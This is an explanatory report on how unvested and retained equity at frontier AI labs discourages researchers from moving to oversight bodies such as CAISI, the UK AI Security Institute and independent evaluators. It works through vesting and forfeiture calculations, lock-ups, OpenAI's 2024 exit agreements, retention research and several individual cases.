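# Unvested and Retained AI Lab Equity as a Barrier to Joining Oversight Bodies

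## What AI lab staff own and who wants to hire them

Companies that develop frontier AI models (the "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) pay their researchers in both cash and equity (shares or rights to shares). Employees receive the equity over several years, and those who resign normally give up whatever they have not yet received. Some of these researchers are in demand at oversight bodies, which are government institutes, independent evaluators and nonprofits that test, audit or scrutinise the labs, because few people outside the labs have trained or tested frontier models. Researchers who take such jobs usually lose part of their equity and keep the rest. The prospect of losing equity may deter people from moving, and the part they keep gives them a financial stake in a company they may have to judge.

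### How equity pay works

Cash pay at the top of the field is high. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described reported cash packages in the high six and seven figures at companies such as Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff also receive equity, whose rules are easiest to explain with an invented example.

Lena joins a private lab, which grants her 48,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver one share once the holder has met stated conditions, usually continued employment. Her vesting schedule, the timetable for meeting that condition, runs for four years with a one-year cliff, which means nothing vests until her first anniversary. A quarter of the grant vests on that date, and 1,000 units vest each month after that.

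| Lena resigns after | Units past the employment condition | Units she forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 48,000 |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| 30 months | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| 48 months | 48,000 | 0 |

Vesting over four years with a one-year cliff is common at US technology companies, but employers can set other terms. According to Kahn and Goldman, Google and Meta have offered AI researchers much faster schedules, so that some could turn equity into cash within months. Researchers on such schedules have less to lose by leaving. But employers often add new grants over time, each with its own schedule, so a long-serving researcher may never reach the bottom row of the table.

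Some staff instead hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price and vest in much the same way. Suppose Lena's grant had been 48,000 options at $3 and the share is now worth $83. After 30 months she could pay $90,000 for shares worth $2.49 million. Vested options often lapse if they are not exercised within a set period after resignation, commonly 90 days at US companies. If Lena left a private lab, she might therefore have to pay the exercise price, and perhaps tax, for shares she could not yet sell, or lose options that had already vested. According to Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, Anthropic employees may have options, RSUs, shares or a combination, with very different tax consequences.

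Private companies often attach a second condition to RSUs. Besides serving the time, the holder must wait until the company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. This is mostly for tax reasons, because the United States taxes shares as income when they are delivered, and without the second condition staff would owe tax on shares they had no buyer for. So at month 30 Lena has met the employment condition for 30,000 units but still owns no shares. Her grant agreement determines whether she keeps those units if she resigns. Many companies leave them in place for some years in case of a listing, while others cancel them. If Lena keeps hers, she joins an oversight body with a claim that pays out only if her old lab is sold or listed, which is at least as direct a stake in its fortunes as a share would be.

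Owners of private shares can sometimes sell them in a tender offer, an organised sale to the company or to investors. The company largely controls the timing, and it may cap how much each person sells or exclude former staff.

A listing creates a public market for the shares, but usually not everyone can sell at once. Employees and other insiders typically sign lock-up agreements before the listing, promising not to sell for a set period. Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages. Current and former employees and consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares from the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts the cap at 10% of that group's locked-up securities. Further batches, not all of them held by staff, are released on 15 December, 5 January, 19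 January and 2 February, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Another 1.7 billion shares are released after the company's annual results, with more to follow over the next year. The restrictions also cover former employees, so a researcher who has already left for an oversight body may still have to wait to sell.

Shares can lose value while their holders wait to sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the second at $88.30. A holder of 30,000 shares would have been almost $700,000 poorer on paper by then. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, offered its shares at $135 in June 2026, and they later reached $225. They traded at about $111 on 6 August, when the first lock-up expiry allowed holders to sell more than 900 million shares, according to Condon (2026), in *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance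 to sell*.

Anthropic's listing also gives a rough idea of how much is at stake across a whole lab. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) describes a $232 billion windfall for "roughly 5,300 employees", which is too generous because more than a third of that sum was in RSUs that had not yet met their employment condition. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the final prospectus, lists 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion under RSUs. The RSUs come to about $85 billion at the offer price of $83, and under the usual terms anyone who resigned would lose their part of it.

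That total averages about $16 million per employee. Anthropic published totals but no distribution, and a few early or senior people may account for much of the sum. The total also excludes shares that staff already own outright and does not separate vested from unvested options. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one researcher would give up.

### Which labs are listed

As of early December 2026, Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, where its shares have traded under the symbol ANT since 19 November, according to Anthropic (2026). xAI is not listed itself, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as its owner. SpaceX has been public since June, so xAI equity is now tied to a listed share. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has traded publicly for two decades.

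OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary paperwork with the US securities regulator in June, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). As of late October, the listing was expected in 2027, according to the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI* (2026).

Listed shares can be sold at a public price on any trading day once any lock-up ends, but private shares have no such market, so an official whose employer demands a sale may be unable to comply. US ethics rules also have an exemption for small holdings that covers listed shares but not private ones.

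### The bodies that recruit lab staff

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025, NIST announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In the second half of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is the handier label. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the same mission as the 2025 announcement, to be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, but replaces "AI" with "SI".

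CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If spread evenly, Anthropic's unvested RSUs would come to $16 million per employee, more than CAISI receives in a year.

CAISI also had no permanent director as of November 2026. In April, the administration hired Collin Burns as director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reported that officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November.

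Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Congress had already begun asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The centre has released a draft guide to evaluation, though, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027. Even so, a lab researcher considering a job there has to think about more than the pay, and shareholdings are only one of the pressures on the centre's independence.

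Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in early 2025. It tests frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the labs, and does its own safety research. From early on it recruited senior people from the labs, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, so lab staff do make this move, though equity rules may affect how often.

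The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more formal power than CAISI. It supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. An AI Office official who owns lab shares could therefore work on a decision that directly costs the lab money, whereas a CAISI tester affects a lab mainly through findings and advice.

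Private evaluators do related work without state authority. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could pose catastrophic risks. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour, such as hiding their aims from their overseers. Both often rely on labs for access to unreleased models. Their staff work under private contracts, so the evaluators themselves largely set the rules on what staff may own.

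All of these bodies compete with the labs for staff. A lab that wants a rival's researcher can offer a new grant to replace the forfeited one. Axios reports in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that some researchers want Anthropic or OpenAI equity before a listing, and that researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their own technical approach. An oversight body usually cannot match the grant, but it may compete better on influence, depending on the body and how much people listen to it.

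### Forfeiture and conflict of interest

Discussions of such moves often use four terms. A conflict of interest exists when a person's private interest could influence how they do their job, or could reasonably appear to. Recusal means staying out of a matter in which one has a disqualifying interest. Divestiture means disposing of a holding, usually by selling it, to remove the conflict. A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. US law sets precise tests for these terms, but their plain meanings are enough to show the difficulty.

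Suppose Lena's lab has now gone public, its shares trade at $83, and she leaves for an oversight body after 30 months. She forfeits 18,000 units worth $1.49 million and keeps 30,000 shares worth $2.49 million before tax. The forfeiture is a one-time cost of taking the job, but the shares she keeps create a conflict of interest once she starts work. If a damaging test result from her team knocked 10% off the lab's share price, she would lose $249,000, more than most civil servants earn in a year.

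The lab could spare her the loss by accelerating her vesting, which means handing over the remaining units ahead of schedule. That would make the move much easier to accept. But she would then hold 48,000 shares, and the same 10% fall would cost her $398,000. She would also have received a $1.49 million favour from a company she may be about to examine. Letting her units continue to vest while she serves has a similar but more gradual effect, because her stake grows every month and still comes from the lab.

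Remedies for the conflict of interest can themselves make leaving the lab more expensive. If the oversight body insists on divestiture, Lena may have to sell at a bad price and pay tax earlier than she planned. If a lock-up still binds her, or if her lab is private, she may be unable to sell at all, and a strict divestiture rule would then keep her out of the job. Recusal does not deter her, because she loses nothing by it. But it limits her new employer, which hired her partly for what she knows about one of a handful of frontier labs and now cannot use her on that lab's models. A waiver would let her work on those models, but she would still hold her stake in the lab.

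Cash seems the cleanest way to compensate her for the lost units because its value doesn't depend on the lab's share price. But she would still have the 30,000 retained shares to deal with, and someone would have to fund the payment. At CAISI, paying $1.49 million for one recruit would use about 15% of the centre's budget for the year.

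## Working out how much equity a move would forfeit

Replacing a recruit's lost equity requires an estimate of how much the recruit would lose. The calculation has five steps: reading the grant, separating vested units from unvested ones, pricing both, discounting for the difficulty of selling and the risk of holding, and subtracting whatever the recruit would regain by later returning to the lab. The first three steps are mostly arithmetic, but the last two rest on guesses, so two careful people can reach answers that differ by millions of dollars.

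### The calculation

Omar joins a private lab with a $4 million RSU grant. Labs often quote a grant in dollars and convert it into units at the current share price. At $25 a share, Omar gets 160,000 units, which vest monthly over 48 months with no cliff. He resigns at month 18, when the share price has doubled to $50.

He starts with the grant agreement, where he looks up the number of units, the vesting start date, the vesting schedule and any second condition, such as a listing. He can't use the $4 million figure in his offer letter, because it went out of date as soon as the share price moved. Some of what he holds may also have no cash value, and he counts that as zero. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few matters and no economic rights.

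Next he splits the grant. He has served 18 of 48 months, or 37.5%, so 60,000 units have vested and 100,000 have not. At $50 each, he keeps $3 million and forfeits $5 million. With N units vesting evenly over T months, a departure at month m and a share price of P, the formula is:

forfeited value = N × (T − m) / T × P

For options, the calculation first subtracts the exercise price from P. Omar is giving up more than the whole grant was worth when he joined, even though he has already served more than a third of the vesting period.

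Pricing is simple for a listed lab, but a private one may have several "latest" prices: those from the last funding round, the last tender offer, and the valuation the company commissions for tax purposes, which is usually the lowest. Augment, a trading platform for private shares that has a position in Anthropic, argues that a tender price is just what the company and its existing investors agree on. The choice of price can greatly change the estimate. In February 2026, Anthropic was planning to let staff sell at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By late May, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Even allowing for the shares sold in between, the price per share had more than doubled, so an employee still using the tender price in June would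 have understated the forfeiture by more than half.

A dollar of unvested lab equity is worth less to Omar than a dollar in the bank, because he can't readily sell private shares and too much of his wealth depends on one company. Valuers have no single standard discount for this, so it is best to try several. A 20% discount turns his $5 million into $4 million, and a 40% discount turns it into $3 million. The discount should be smaller if the starting price is already low, such as a tender price well below what outside buyers would pay, or he will count the same problem twice. A listing removes most of the illiquidity once the lock-up ends, but he still bears the risk of having too much of his wealth in one company.

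The last step is to estimate the value of returning. Suppose Omar plans to spend two years at an oversight body and then go back to his lab. He would return at month 42, with six months left on his original vesting schedule. Labs don't normally restore forfeited units, but they may offer a new grant. If the new grant vests at the same rate as the old one, he would earn $1 million in those six months, valued at today's price. The comparison stops there because he would have needed new grants after that even if he had stayed.

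With a 30% discount throughout and an even chance of being rehired, the full calculation looks like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unvested units at the latest price | $5.00 million |
| After a 30% discount | $3.50 million |
| Value of returning: $1 million, less 30%, times a 50% chance | $0.35 million |
| Net cost of the move | $3.15 million |

Even the $3.15 million may overstate the equity Omar would forfeit, because it is pay for work he has not done yet. If he would have left the lab within a year anyway, at most 40,000 more units would have vested, worth $2 million before any discount. To compare the two jobs as a whole, he would also have to add any drop in salary.

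His equity is also so hard to match because the share price has doubled. The lab meant to pay him $1 million a year in shares and is now in effect paying him $2 million. A new employer that matched the original offer would pay him $1 million a year less than he gets now.

### What changes the answer

The following table varies one fact at a time and omits the discount. The share price is $50 unless stated otherwise.

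| Case | Omar keeps | Omar forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| One-year cliff, leaves at month 11 | $0 | $8.0 million |
| Extra grant of 48,000 units at month 12 | $3.3 million | $7.1 million |
| Share price falls back to $25 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Two years away, then rehired at the same rate | $3.0 million | $4.0 million, net |

A cliff affects only people who leave before it. Without one, Omar would have kept about $1.8 million if he left at month 11. If he left at month 18, a one-year cliff would have made no difference.

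Additional grants, usually called refreshers, push the cost of leaving back up. By month 18 Omar has vested only 6,000 of the 48,000 new units, so the refresher adds $0.3 million to what he keeps and $2.1 million to what he loses. A lab that grants refreshers every year can keep the forfeiture roughly level for as long as someone stays.

A fall in the share price reduces the value of the equity a person would forfeit by leaving. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a sharp drop in the shares of Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who still held shares. Options magnify the effect of a fall. If Omar had options with a $25 exercise price, a fall to $25 would leave him with nothing to gain by exercising them.

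Being rehired would recover only part of what he gave up, because he would be away for 24 of his 30 remaining months of vesting, and a new grant could only make up for the last six. The outcome also depends on the share price while he is gone. If it doubled again to $100, the units he gave up would be worth $10 million, but a new grant set in dollars would still bring him only $1 million by month 48. If it halved, he would have given up $2.5 million and recovered $1 million. He could do better if the lab offered a large signing payment, or if it had put him on unpaid leave and let the grant keep vesting.

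Labs rehire people, sometimes on generous terms. In January 2026, three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, went back to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that some people at Thinking Machines "are being offered insane packages to return". Axios later reported that a fourth founding member, Lilian Weng, was also rejoining OpenAI. But all four came from a rival that was building models, and someone who has spent two years testing other people's models may not get as good an offer. Axios also found that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Anyone who shares that view has reason to assume a lower chance of a good offer in two years.

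### Grant sizes and cliffs at the labs

Labs don't publish what individual researchers receive, so the available figures are averages and estimates. Omar's grant is not extravagant by those figures. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported this $1.5 million average for a workforce of about 4,000. If the figure is annual, as such averages usually are, it comes to $6 million over four years. But it is a poor guide to a new recruit's grant, because a company's total stock compensation covers overlapping grants made at different times.

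Equity varies widely among Anthropic employees. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires, about one employee in thirteen, would be worth $100 million or more at the offer price. Many of them joined when the shares cost a tiny fraction of $83, and much of their equity has probably vested. A researcher who joined in 2026 may own far less equity but forfeit a larger share of it by leaving.

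Cliffs have been getting shorter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from the usual one year to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff, and that xAI made a similar change that summer. Despite the headline, OpenAI ended only the wait before the first units vest. The rest of a grant still vests over time, and employees who leave still lose the unvested part.

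OpenAI ended its one-year vesting cliff so that new staff could take risks without worrying that they might be let go before they received any equity (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The change also makes it easier for anyone in their first year to leave for a government institute, though that was not its aim. Walker (2025), writing for the equity-software company Carta in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought the change was unlikely to alter start-up equity everywhere.

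### When staff have been able to sell

Tender offers affect both the price and the discount. OpenAI has run the largest. Its staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The last two offers valued the company at $500 billion and $852 billion. In 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, from both current and former employees, instead of bringing in outside investors.

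Access has been uneven, though. About 600 people sold shares in October 2025, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 reached the $30 million cap, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years, so Omar, at month 18, could not have sold any of his shares, which were worth $3 million on paper. A researcher in his position should discount his equity more than a colleague who joined three years earlier.

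Anthropic's staff sold less in their 2026 tender than the reported $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had hoped to buy. One possible reason is that some employees preferred to wait for the listing. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total that staff at the two companies had cashed out by June at US$14 billion.

The lock-up has limited share sales by Anthropic's staff since the listing. According to Fore, non-founders could sell 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% once the company reports its 2026 results.

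### What a company can still do to vested equity

So far the calculation has treated Omar's vested $3 million as safe. It usually is, but "vested" means only that he has met the employment condition, and the plan documents may still give the company several powers over that equity.

A repurchase right lets the company buy back a leaver's shares, whether or not the leaver wants to sell. How much the leaver loses depends mostly on the price. A buyback at fair market value would give Omar $3 million in cash, but if the lab then listed at $100 a share, he would have missed out on another $3 million. Harsher clauses let the company pay only what the employee originally paid, usually after a dismissal for misconduct. Repurchase rights commonly end when a company lists. A researcher joining an oversight body might even welcome a buyback at a fair price, because it would remove the retained stake.

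Option holders who leave can lose more to exercise deadlines than to any deliberate act by the company. EconoTimes puts the cost of exercising all of Anthropic's outstanding options at about $5.2 billion, and the tax due on exercise can be much larger than the exercise price. Some companies give leavers years to exercise instead of the common 90 days, and for an early employee the longer window can be worth more than several months of vesting.

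Former staff who are excluded from tender offers can be left holding their shares until the company goes public, if they have no other permitted way to sell. Many plans also restrict private sales by requiring the company's consent or giving it the first chance to buy.

Finally, a company may ask a departing employee to sign an exit agreement, which often includes a release of legal claims and a promise not to criticise the company. Normally the company offers something new in return, such as severance pay. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been using equity its staff had already earned to get them to sign.

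### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, then held as "profit participation units", which were claims on OpenAI's future profits. Kokotajlo refused, and left believing he had given up his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had the usual duty to protect OpenAI's confidential information.

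The terms became public in mid-May, days after two of OpenAI's best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The news site Vox described the agreements and later published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' units or keep them out of share sales. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he had not known about the provision, although Vox found his signature on documents containing such powers.

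At first, OpenAI did little more than invite worried former staff to get in touch. Within a week, it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise, unless the promise was mutual, and said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers. So Kokotajlo kept his units after all. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI.

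OpenAI soon extended its policy change to share sales. In June 2024, CNBC reported that former employees would be able to sell in tender offers on the same terms as current employees, and the 2026 buyback included former staff. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic said that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

The episode changes the calculation for anyone facing similar terms. Under the old papers, Omar's decision would have put all $8 million at risk, because keeping the $3 million he had already earned would have depended on his signature. Signing would have protected the money but could have defeated the purpose of the move, since an evaluator who has promised never to criticise a lab can hardly publish a bad test result about its models. If the promise is secret, the new employer may not know about it.

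The law offers only partial protection. A federal securities rule that long predates the episode forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done this. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred large developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither rule directly addresses a company that makes people sign an agreement to keep their vested equity. OpenAI's promise does, but it covers only OpenAI. Wording in the equity plan itself would protect a departing employee better than a public statement, which later management could go back on.

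### Clauses to read before resigning

A researcher should collect the plan rules, every grant agreement and any draft exit agreement before giving notice, and have a lawyer read them. These are the terms to look for:

- The vesting dates of every grant, refreshers included. For Omar, one more month of work is worth about $167,000, and a resignation a few days before a cliff can cost a quarter of a grant.
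- Any second condition on RSUs, such as a listing, and the date on which units lapse if the company has not met it.
- The deadline for exercising options after leaving, the total cost, and whether the company will accept some of the shares as payment.
- Repurchase rights: what triggers them, who sets the price, and how long the company has to decide.
- Rules on selling. Can former staff join tender offers, with what cap, and after how long a holding period? If the company has listed, when does the lock-up release their shares?
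- Clauses that cancel vested equity for "cause", for breach of contract or for joining a competitor. Some definitions of a competitor may be broad enough to cover an evaluator that works with rival labs.
- What the exit agreement offers in return for a signature. If the answer is equity that has already vested, the researcher should ask which clause of the plan allows that.
- Promises not to criticise the company or reveal the agreement, and any exceptions for regulators, government employers and published research. In California, employers must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement.
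- The company's power to change the plan after someone has left, and whether it needs that person's consent.
- Any offer to restore forfeited units on a return to the lab. Unless it is in writing, it should count for nothing in the calculation.

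## How far forfeiture keeps researchers out of oversight work

A calculation like Omar's shows how much money a move would cost someone, but not how many people would stay put because of it. The closest evidence comes from executives and ordinary employees in other industries. It shows fairly clearly that unvested equity makes people stay longer. The evidence is less clear on whether they stay for good, or on how much equity matters compared with the lower salaries and political risks of oversight work.

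### Executives whose options vested early

The ideal experiment would free some people from forfeiture at random and count how many left. A 2005 change in US accounting rules came close. The new standard, FAS 123-R, made companies count staff options as an expense, including unvested options from earlier years. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the standard took effect. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, identified 723 companies that did this for their executives. On average, a CEO's options vested 19 months sooner, and a CEO who left could keep another $0.8 million, about a year's equity pay.

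Comparing companies that vested equity early with those that didn't would be misleading, because some may have been struggling already and some may have been giving a parting gift to a boss who was about to leave. Jochem and colleagues therefore compared companies with different deadlines. Companies whose financial years ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those with years ending between January and May had until 2006. Companies had chosen these dates years before, for unrelated reasons. Departures rose first at the companies with the 2005 deadline and a year later at the others, as would be expected if early vesting caused them.

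When the share of options that vested early rose by one standard deviation, the annual rate of voluntary CEO departures rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, the rate rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The increase was greater among CEOs who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest.

A draft of the study, *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015), checked the result against outside directors, who sit on company boards but hold little unvested equity, and found they were no more likely to leave after the change. According to the draft, the size of the effect may differ at companies whose decision did not depend on the accounting deadline. Earlier studies had found no link between unvested equity and executive departures, possibly because boards lengthen vesting periods during industry booms, when executives also get more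 outside offers, so the two effects cancel out in a simple comparison.

### Employees who wait and then leave

*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied companies that gave options to a broad range of staff, usually with a three-year vesting period. In the three years after a large grant, annual departures fell by about 2% of the workforce. The researchers assumed that a typical company loses 20% of its staff each year and that half of them hold the options. On those figures, departures among option holders fell by about a fifth. The fall appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which suggests that people stayed because their unvested options were valuable.

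In the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, departures jumped, reversing 87% of the earlier fall. The table applies these figures to 100 option holders, assuming the company replaces everyone who leaves.

| Year after the grant | Departures without options | Departures with options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | about 30 |
| Total | 80 | about 78 |

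Records of individual employees show the same pattern. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found that option holders' quitting rate rose 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. They estimate that people had delayed leaving by three to five months.

So options seem to delay most departures rather than prevent them. Some of the jump among CEOs may also reflect timing, since a CEO who left early in 2006 might otherwise have left 19 months later.

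### What carries over to AI researchers

The basic incentive is the same at an AI lab, but the sums are larger. The CEOs stood to lose about one year's equity pay, while Omar would forfeit $5 million, or two and a half years' worth at the current share price. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that options keep people in their jobs when the company's value has risen steeply, as the labs' values have. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at its 2025 share buyback, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*, and $965 billion by May 2026. *The Option To Quit*, an earlier version of the options study published by the US Census Bureau, found a bigger effect at companies that led their markets.

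The jump in departures after vesting may not carry over to AI labs. It depends on people reaching a date when most of their equity has vested, and new grants each year can keep pushing that date back. A researcher could then put off leaving repeatedly. Even one delay can prevent a move, because a government post won't stay open for two years while a candidate's shares vest.

The studies also contain little information about where people went. Many leavers probably took other private-sector jobs, where the new employer can pay for what they forfeit. Equity grants seem designed mainly to prevent such moves. The finance professors Erik Lie and Tingting Que, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020), looked at what happened when state courts made it easier to stop employees with trade secrets from joining a rival. Companies in those states responded by granting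 fewer options. When three states dropped this doctrine, companies there granted more. The cuts were larger at companies that spent heavily on research, and cuts in ordinary employees' options were larger where rivals were nearby.

Azim, Bova and Li, in *The Impact of FAS 123R on Employee Retention*, found that companies used fewer options after the accounting change, and that employee turnover then rose more in US metropolitan areas where employers had less power to enforce non-compete agreements. California, where most of the US labs are based, generally does not enforce such agreements, so equity is one of the labs' main tools for keeping staff.

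These grants are meant to guard against competitors, but they hurt oversight bodies more. OpenAI can compensate an Anthropic researcher for forfeited equity, which CAISI can't do. This is a reason to expect forfeiture to deter moves into oversight more than job changes in general. But people who want to do oversight work have usually accepted that it pays less, and may be less sensitive to money than the average CEO. Because these two differences have opposite effects, the fourfold increase among CEOs is not a sound forecast for AI researchers.

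### Collin Burns and the CAISI job

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, lost the CAISI directorship within days in April 2026. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but it was later corrected. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), on Fall's resignation in July, gave the same account of Burns's onboarding.

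By contrast, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says Burns left less than a week after taking office, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days. Both versions could be true, because onboarding can continue after someone's first day.

Burns was most likely removed for political reasons. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Straight Arrow attributes Burns's removal to his ties to Anthropic. The department did not give that reason, and an official told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

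Neither Mitchell nor NDTV reports what happened to the researcher's Anthropic equity. Mitchell calls him a former Anthropic researcher, which suggests he had already resigned. If so, under the usual terms he would have lost his unvested equity, and losing the government job would not have restored it. Anthropic could have made an exception, but neither account suggests that it did.

Forfeiture did not stop Burns from accepting the job. His case matters more for what other researchers may have learned from it. Researchers lose their unvested equity when they resign from the lab, which may be before the new job is secure. If Omar thought there was a one-in-four chance that the government would drop him in his first week, he would be taking a one-in-four risk of ending up without the $5 million or a job. A researcher on leave whose lab had kept the equity grant in place could go back. Job insecurity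 and forfeiture therefore make each other worse, and fixing either would make the job easier to accept.

The obstacle Burns faced may have been temporary. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying that Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). But a researcher deciding in April could not have counted on that change.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

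Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios that equity began to vest after six months and that he left before any of his had vested. If his grant followed the usual four-year schedule, an eighth of it would have vested had he stayed two more months.

Coxon plainly didn't time his departure around the vesting cliff. Giving up his Anthropic equity also made his warning more credible, because nobody could say he was talking up Anthropic's importance to raise the value of his own shares. Forfeiture can occasionally help a lab's critic gain public trust. But Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main competitor, and someone with no Anthropic shares can have a financial interest in how Anthropic does. His OpenAI equity isn't evidence of bad faith, and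 a warning about the whole industry would be a poor way to promote OpenAI.

Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about oversight jobs than it may seem. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes him as an independent AI critic giving a round of interviews, not as a recruit to a government institute or an evaluator. A critic can give interviews without a job offer, security clearance or ethics review, and without first selling shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 and later founded a forecasting nonprofit, came closer to moving into oversight work.

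Axios contrasts Coxon with AI researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If Axios is right about the vesting, the timing of their resignations fits the evidence that people wait for their equity to vest before leaving.

### The people who stayed

Burns, Coxon and Kokotajlo all left, so their cases can't show how often equity keeps researchers from leaving. A researcher who sees how much they would forfeit and decides to stay doesn't make the news, and may never contact an oversight body.

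If forfeiture stopped 15 of the 20 lab researchers who would otherwise take oversight jobs each year, outsiders would see five moves. They would also see five if only five researchers had ever been interested. The number of moves therefore can't show how many researchers forfeiture stops. Interviews with the people who moved can't show it either, because in both cases all five could truthfully say that equity had not stopped them.

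Recruiters see a little more, because some candidates turn them down. The US Office of Personnel Management has said that forfeiture would be unworkable for recruits, which shows that at least one employer takes the problem seriously. But recruiters don't hear from people who ruled out the job without applying, and candidates who decline may cite money because that is easier than telling a government institute that its work seems unimportant.

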